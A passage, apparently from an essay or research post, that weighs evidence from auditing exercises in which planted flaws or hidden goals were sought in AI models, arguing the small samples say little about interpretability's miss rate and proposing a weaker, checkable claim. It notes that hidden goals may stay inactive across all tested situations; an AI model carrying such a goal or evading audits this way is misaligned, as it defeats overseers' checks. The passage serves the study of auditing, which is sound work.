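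These results are encouraging, but they show little about how well interpretability works by itself. Most of the exercises tested an automated audit of behaviour, all of them used models weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic tried hard to make the flaw difficult to find in only one of them. The samples are also small. A method that misses 63% of flaws would still find three out of three about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than 5% of a given kind of flaw, auditors would have to find 59 out of 59.

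Those 59 flaws would have to be realistic and different from one another, and auditors would have to look for them without knowing what they were. The developer could then support a claim such as "We searched the released weights in 10,000 situations, using a method that found 59 of 59 realistic planted goals, and found no sign of a hidden goal." This claim is much weaker than "this model has no hidden goal", and it doesn't cover goals that stay inactive in all 10,000 situations. But other people can check it, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole model.
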